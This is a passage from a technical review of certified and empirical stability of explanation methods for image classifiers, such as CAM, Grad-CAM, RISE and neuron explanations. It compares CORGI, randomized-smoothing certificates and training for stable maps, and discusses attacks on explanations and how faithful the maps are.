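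To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they arranged four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and computed a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall in that class's quarter of the grid. A map unrelated to the class would score about 25%.

RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best balance of stability and localisation. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, while layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score backwards through the network. Most other gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels when applied to the input image. All methods were more stable when applied to the last convolutional layer.

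CAM performed well at that layer, which its formula is designed for. With K = 10%, CAM and the related Grad-CAM identified the correct quarter with near-perfect accuracy on an 18-layer network. The other three methods in the same family fell below chance as the certified radius grew, but these two did not.

However, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, had the highest rates of certified pixels in the last layer. Their maps located the correct quarter no better than chance. The maps were very stable because they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image, which Anani and colleagues trace to max-pooling. Deleting the marked pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, but Anani and colleagues suspect that holes in a grid pattern disturb the network wherever they fall.

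Anani and colleagues claim the first pixel-level certification and do not cite CORGI. The claim holds if it means certifying pixels of the input image for any attribution method, since CORGI certifies only the coarser cells of class activation maps. But they also describe earlier guarantees as bounds on a similarity score for the whole image. That description does not fit CORGI, which had already proved for each cell whether it stays inside or outside the top-k set.

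Their approach has the advantage that it can abstain on unstable pixels and certify the rest, while a single unstable cell can prevent CORGI's all-or-nothing test from certifying the whole set. CORGI's bounds would also allow cells to be certified individually, because a cell p is certain to stay in the top k if at most k − 1 other cells have an upper bound above its lower bound L(p).

### What the two kinds of guarantee cover

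CORGI's guarantee is deterministic and covers the original network's map, which is the one a user would look at. The smoothed guarantee has a small probability of being wrong and covers a summary of 100 maps of noisy images instead. Noise with σ = 0.15 typically shifts each pixel value by tens of grey levels, so the smoothed map may highlight different regions from the original. An attack within the certified radius could therefore still change the original map. However, smoothing works for almost any explanation method and for networks well beyond those CORGI can certify.

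The radii are not directly comparable either, because they use different norms. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical paper on certified robustness, give a rule for converting them. An ℓ2 radius R on d input values guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values of an ImageNet input, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.10 shrinks to 0.00026. That is about a fifteenth of a grey level. If only one value changes, the comparison comes out the other way:

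| Certificate | Safe change if all values move equally | Safe change if one value moves |
|---|---|---|
| CORGI, sample sign | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Levine and colleagues | 0.00008 | 0.03 |
| Anani and colleagues | 0.00026 | 0.10 |

The table assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. It does not rank the methods, because the networks, images and maps differ, but neither kind of certificate covers all the changes the other does. CORGI allows more change spread over the whole picture, while smoothing allows a single pixel value to move by about 25 grey levels. The result of Kumar and colleagues suggests that other noise distributions would not remove smoothing's weakness against widespread changes. No shared benchmark compares the two approaches, and Cullen and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP covers only methods that pass bounds through the network.

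### Changes to a dataset, and attacks outside the certificate

Random sampling can also certify explanations against changes other than image noise. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour on their own. Researchers find a circuit by running a search algorithm on a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. Swapping a few photographs can produce a quite different circuit.

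The certified version runs the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the search selects consistently. With the default settings for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of a subset, and a component must appear in more than 95% of searches. The guarantee then covers one added, removed or replaced example, again with 99.9% confidence. Larger datasets allow guarantees that cover more changes, up to 59.

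On a 101-layer network, certified circuits needed 34% of the components, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. They classified 95% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. These accuracy figures should be read with some caution because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

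Exact verification of circuits is still limited to small networks and datasets. Anani and colleagues mention concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that certifies a fixed circuit against changes to the input image. One of the three datasets in that work is the set of German traffic signs used to test CORGI six years earlier.

A larger radius would not remove all the risks that Cullen and colleagues describe. A certificate for a predicted class gives a distance within which the class stays the same, but it does not show that the class is correct. Even an already attacked image can receive a certificate. Likewise, if an attacker has moved the highlighted positions from the sign to the background, CORGI can certify the background positions. A bound on pixel changes also does not usually cover rotating or shifting the image, which may look harmless but can change many pixel values by large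 amounts.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, and that certificates could then amount to "security theater". They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can use the radius to skip areas where searching is pointless. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

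## Stable explanations, robust classification and faithfulness

CORGI certifies that an explanation is stable, meaning that small changes to the image do not alter the top-k set. Stability is easy to confuse with robustness and faithfulness. A classification is robust if small changes to the image do not alter the predicted class, and an explanation is faithful if it shows what the network's output depends on.

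The predicted class can change even when the top-k set is stable. In the earlier example, the values of the four-position map (8, 6, 2, 0) add up to a class score of 16. Suppose a rival class scores 15 and a perturbation lowers the map to (7, 5, 1.5, 0) without affecting the rival. The top two positions stay the same, but the score drops to 13.5, so the network now predicts the rival. CORGI's bounds do not rule this out, because at δ = 0.005, where the top-2 set passes the test, they allow each map value to move by up to 1.5.

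Conversely, a near-tie at place k can make the top-k set unstable even when the classification is robust. If the map (8, 4.01, 4, 0) changes to (8, 4, 4.01, 0), the top-2 set changes but the class score stays at 16.01, far above the nearest rival's score of 5.

Cases like the first example justify taking the smaller of the two certified radii, as Gu and colleagues propose, even though the map's radius was almost always the smaller one on their network.

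### From a stable map to a stable class

Earlier in 2020, Liu, Chen and Daniel had co-written *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which does connect the two kinds of stability. They argue that an attack can hardly change the class without also changing the explanation, provided the change in the explanation is measured properly.

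Their argument starts from completeness, meaning that the values of a class's map add up to the class score. Class activation maps have this property, and so do integrated gradients, except that their values add up to the class score minus the score of a baseline image, such as a black one.

The measure they propose covers two classes. Let y be the class of the original image x, and y′ the class that the network predicts for the perturbed image x′. Write I(x, c) for the map of class c, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values over all positions (the ℓ1 norm). The interpretation discrepancy is

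D = ½ ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ½ ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁.

Proposition 1 states that every successful attack satisfies

D ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x)),

where f_c is the score of class c. The right-hand side is half the lead that the original class had over the new one. The proof takes three steps:

1. The absolute changes in a map add up to at least the change in its total. By completeness, the map of y therefore changes by at least f_y(x) − f_y(x′), and the map of y′ by at least f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x).
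2. Added together, these two amounts equal the original lead, f_y(x) − f_y′(x), plus the new lead, f_y′(x′) − f_y(x′).
3. The new lead can't be negative, because the network predicts y′ for x′. Dropping it and halving the rest gives the bound.

The proposition still holds if the last layer has a bias, because the bias cancels in the differences. The bound does not depend on the size of the perturbation, so a stronger attack can't get below it. Equivalently, an attack towards y′ must fail as long as D stays below half the lead.

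In the first example above, the lead is 1, so D must be at least 0.5. D is 1.25, half of the total change of 2.5 in the original class's map. Boopathy and colleagues compared the two sides of the inequality on small networks and found them close. The median discrepancy was 9.82 against a bound of 8.11 for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and 4.36 against 3.54 for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

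The measure must include the maps of both classes, because an attacker could change the predicted class by raising the total of the rival's map from 15 to 17 while leaving the map of y unchanged. A measure based only on the map of y would not detect this. The choice of norm matters less in principle. The same reasoning works with the ℓ2 norm, but the bound is weaker by a factor of the square root of the number of positions (24 for a map of CORGI's size), because an attacker can spread the change thinly across the map.

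The converse of the proposition does not hold. If the map (8, 6, 2, 0) changed to (0, 2, 6, 8), the discrepancy would be large, but the score would still be 16. Ghorbani and colleagues exploited this when they changed explanations without changing the label.

### Attacks that leave the explanation looking intact

Two papers from 2018 had suggested the opposite. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for perturbations that produce both a wrong class and a map chosen by the attacker. Their attack minimises the sum of a prediction term and the squared distance between the current map and the chosen one. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two large networks and four explanation methods, including CAM. With CAM, the attack changed the class every time, and the new heatmaps looked like those of the original images. It also worked on a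 competition-winning network for diagnosing skin lesions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between prediction and interpretation, meaning that an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does. CAM illustrates the gap clearly, because completeness fixes the total of the map but leaves the attacker free to choose how to distribute it over the positions.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, attacked image classifiers with a visible patch in the corner of the picture, covering 8.2% of its area. An ordinary adversarial patch changed the prediction to the attacker's class in 99.98% of 50,000 images, but 76% of the heat in the Grad-CAM explanation fell on the patch, revealing it. They then added a penalty for heat inside the patch. The new patch still succeeded in 78% of cases, with only 6.8% of the heat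 on it, less than the 8.2% a uniform map would place there. Grad-CAM extends CAM to other architectures by using average gradients as the filter weights.

Boopathy and colleagues reply that both papers looked at the map of a single class. They repeated this kind of attack on a photograph of a monkey, trying to make the network classify it as a fish. When the attack had to preserve only the "monkey" map, it succeeded, but it disturbed the "fish" map even more than an ordinary attack did. Across their CIFAR-10 tests with CAM, the smallest discrepancy an attack could achieve, on a normalised scale, was 1.95 for one class and 2.50 for two.

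This reply is correct about what Proposition 1 covers, but the practical problem remains. Computing D requires the original image and the maps of both classes, whereas a user typically has one image and the map for the predicted class. Suppose the attacked image's map for "fish" looks just like the original image's map for "monkey". The "fish" map then differs greatly from the original image's "fish" map, as the proposition requires, but the user never saw that original map.

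### Training for stable maps

The original images are available during training, so Boopathy and colleagues compute the discrepancy and add it to the ordinary training loss as a penalty. Because they can't know which class an attacker will target, they include the maps of all wrong classes, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each class on the perturbed image. The version called Int uses the perturbation that changes the maps most, while Int2 uses the one most likely to cause a misclassification. Unlike standard adversarial training, neither version trains the network to classify perturbed images correctly.

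They tested the trained networks on 200 images per dataset, with an attack that takes 200 small gradient steps. The table gives the share of images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Dataset and attack size | Adversarial training | Int | Int2 | Int with one class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.170 | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.065 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.890 | 0.790 | 0.845 | 0.125 |
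| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.385 | 0.080 |
| Restricted ImageNet, no attack | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.655 | not tested |
| Restricted ImageNet, 2/255 | 0.455 | 0.570 | 0.545 | not tested |

The poor results with one class agree with the theory. The new method did better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack size used in training. On MNIST, it did worse at the training size of 0.3 and better only against larger attacks. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 percentage points. The attack of 2/255 in the last row is more than twice the training size of 0.003.

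A difference of 0.1 is 20 of the 200 images, which chance would rarely produce, but the gap between 0.890 and 0.845 on MNIST could easily be chance. The CIFAR-10 baseline also looks weak. At the same attack size, adversarial training reached 0.285 on a smaller network with three convolutional layers, well above its 0.170 on the larger network. On the smaller network it also beat both new versions. Int2 scored 0.260, and Int scored 0.215 or 0.230, because the row labels differ between two of the paper's tables. Penalising the second class gained at most three images on this network, and under one reading of the labels it lost ten.

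Completeness also makes it hard to attribute the gains to the explanations themselves. A class score can't change by more than its map does, so penalising changes in the maps also penalises changes in the scores. A good control would penalise only changes in the scores. TRADES, another baseline in the paper, is close to this because it penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. It scored 0.170 on CIFAR-10 and 0.885 on MNIST, so the maps may have contributed something on CIFAR-10 but apparently nothing on MNIST.

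Some defences appear to work only because they make gradients useless to an attacker. Boopathy and colleagues checked the defence for two symptoms of this and found neither. Accuracy fell as the attacks grew larger and as they took more steps. They did not try attacks that need no gradients, and nobody seems to have published a re-test of the defence against stronger attacks. The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists the defence as an extension of an earlier method by Chen and colleagues that stabilises integrated gradients.

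Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) independently tested a related idea in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to produce gradient maps matching those of an adversarially trained network, which made them more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smoother target maps improved robustness further, and they take this as evidence that the method does more than copy an already robust network. They do not offer it as a practical defence because it needs a robust network to begin with. The experiment supports a link between explanations and robustness, but it concerns the content of gradient maps and provides little evidence about the stability of class activation maps.

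### Where CORGI fits in

Boopathy and colleagues measured how far maps move under known attacks and trained networks to reduce this movement. CORGI instead proves that the ranking within one class's map is stable, but this does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Proposition 1 depends on the size of the changes in two classes' maps, which CORGI does not certify. In the first example, the ranking is unchanged, but the discrepancy is 1.25 and the predicted class changes.

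CORGI's bounds could be used in the proposition, since L and U limit how far each map value can move. One would compute them for both classes and add up the largest possible changes. But the same bounds also limit how far the original class's total can fall and the rival's can rise, and comparing those totals is a more direct way to certify the class that never gives a worse result. A CORGI certificate is therefore useful for what it guarantees about the map, and its usefulness depends on whether the map is worth preserving.

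### Whether the map shows what the network uses

In the networks that CORGI covers, a class activation map is faithful in the narrow sense that setting all filters to zero at one position would lower the class score in exact proportion to the map's value there. This is because the class score is the total of the map.

A classifier's decision, however, depends on one class's lead over the others. Suppose the rival's map in the first example is (8, 6, 1, 0), which adds up to 15. Positions 1 and 2 then contribute equally to both classes, and the whole lead comes from position 3, which is outside the top-2 set. CORGI would certify two positions that don't distinguish the classes. This is awkward for traffic signs, many of which share a shape and a coloured border. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes Finer-CAM, a method that looks for the regions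 that distinguish a class from its nearest alternatives. CORGI could certify a simple map of this kind without new theory by using the difference between the two classes' weights in place of w_j.

In a deep network, the area of the image that affects a map position can also be much larger than the spot the heatmap colours. Evidence in one corner can therefore raise the map somewhere else, which may be part of why Subramanya and colleagues could hide their patch. They knew that the patch caused the wrong prediction, so their result is also direct evidence that Grad-CAM can miss what a network uses.

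Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose first fully connected layer ignores the lower part of the last convolutional grid, so the bottom 24% of the image has no influence on the output. They then showed it pictures with one animal at the top and another of the same kind at the bottom. The ℓ2 norm of Grad-CAM's heatmap within the unused strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole map, and six of the seven other methods also highlighted the strip.

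The fault comes from giving each filter a single weight for the whole grid, although the later layers treat locations differently. The original CAM avoids it because global average pooling gives every location the same weight. HiResCAM, the one method that put no heat in the strip, uses a separate gradient for each location. CORGI also avoids the fault because it is restricted to networks with global average pooling. Extending it to Grad-CAM, which Gu and colleagues name as future work, would introduce the fault.

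Stability is not evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues found very stable maps that showed much the same grid for every image, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a similar case. For one network that classifies defects on silicon wafers, Grad-CAM placed a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, across all nine classes. A top-k certificate for such a map could have a large radius, but an inspector would learn nothing about the defect from it.

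Other tests are more favourable. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and records how fast the class probability falls, while an insertion test adds them to an empty image. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order made the probability fall about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random. Grad-CAM++, a variant whose sharper maps fit closely around the fingers, did worse on both tests because the network used the whole hand.

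These results do not carry over between networks. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, the faithfulness of CAM-type maps varies with the architecture and settings. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compared 90 versions of three networks and found no consistent relation between accuracy and one common measure of faithfulness. Explanations were more faithful for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt than for VGG16. The standard forms of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt end in pooling, unlike VGG16. This fits the argument about filter weights, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

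A map that highlights the right object may still be unfaithful, since the network may have relied on the background. Gu and colleagues conclude that their network sees the white bar of a "no entry" sign because the map highlights it, but they report no deletion test or similar check. There is also no correct map to compare with. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that nobody knows beforehand which features of a real photograph a network has learned to use. The paper therefore tests maps on artificial images, made by pasting simple shapes onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, where only the shape can reveal the class.

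Faithfulness can also be proved. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit, a part of a network, as input-robust if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region. A comparable guarantee for heatmaps, which CORGI does not provide, would ensure that changes outside the highlighted area barely affect the class score.

### Explanations of single neurons

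Weng, who moved to the University of California, San Diego, has since studied both properties for neuron explanations, which assign a concept such as "bus" to a single unit of a network. Researchers find the concept by running the network on probing images and picking the one that best matches the places where the unit responds strongly. In *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), a summary of a talk on her work, Weng presents CNN-Cert under robustness and her newer work on neurons under interpretability.

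In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered the probing images rather than the network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five grey levels, changed the concepts assigned to up to 28% of the neurons in deeper layers. Designed perturbations changed the concepts of more than 80% while affecting fewer than 10% of the images. One neuron's label changed from "buses" to "beds". Srivastava and colleagues warn that the developer of a biased network could use this to deceive an auditor who relies on images the developer supplies.

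Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat faithfulness and stability as separate problems with separate guarantees. For faithfulness, they ask how far the match measured on n probing images can differ from the true match over all images of that kind. If the match is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, and there are C candidate concepts, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

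√(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

for all candidates at once. (Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation size.) With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is about 0.023, so the chosen concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best candidate. The best candidate may still be a poor description, and a good description of a neuron does not show how much the network's output depends on it.

To make explanations stable, Yan and colleagues repeat the search on random resamples of the probing images and return a set of concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The theory assumes the images are independent random draws, so it does not cover the tampering that Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated.
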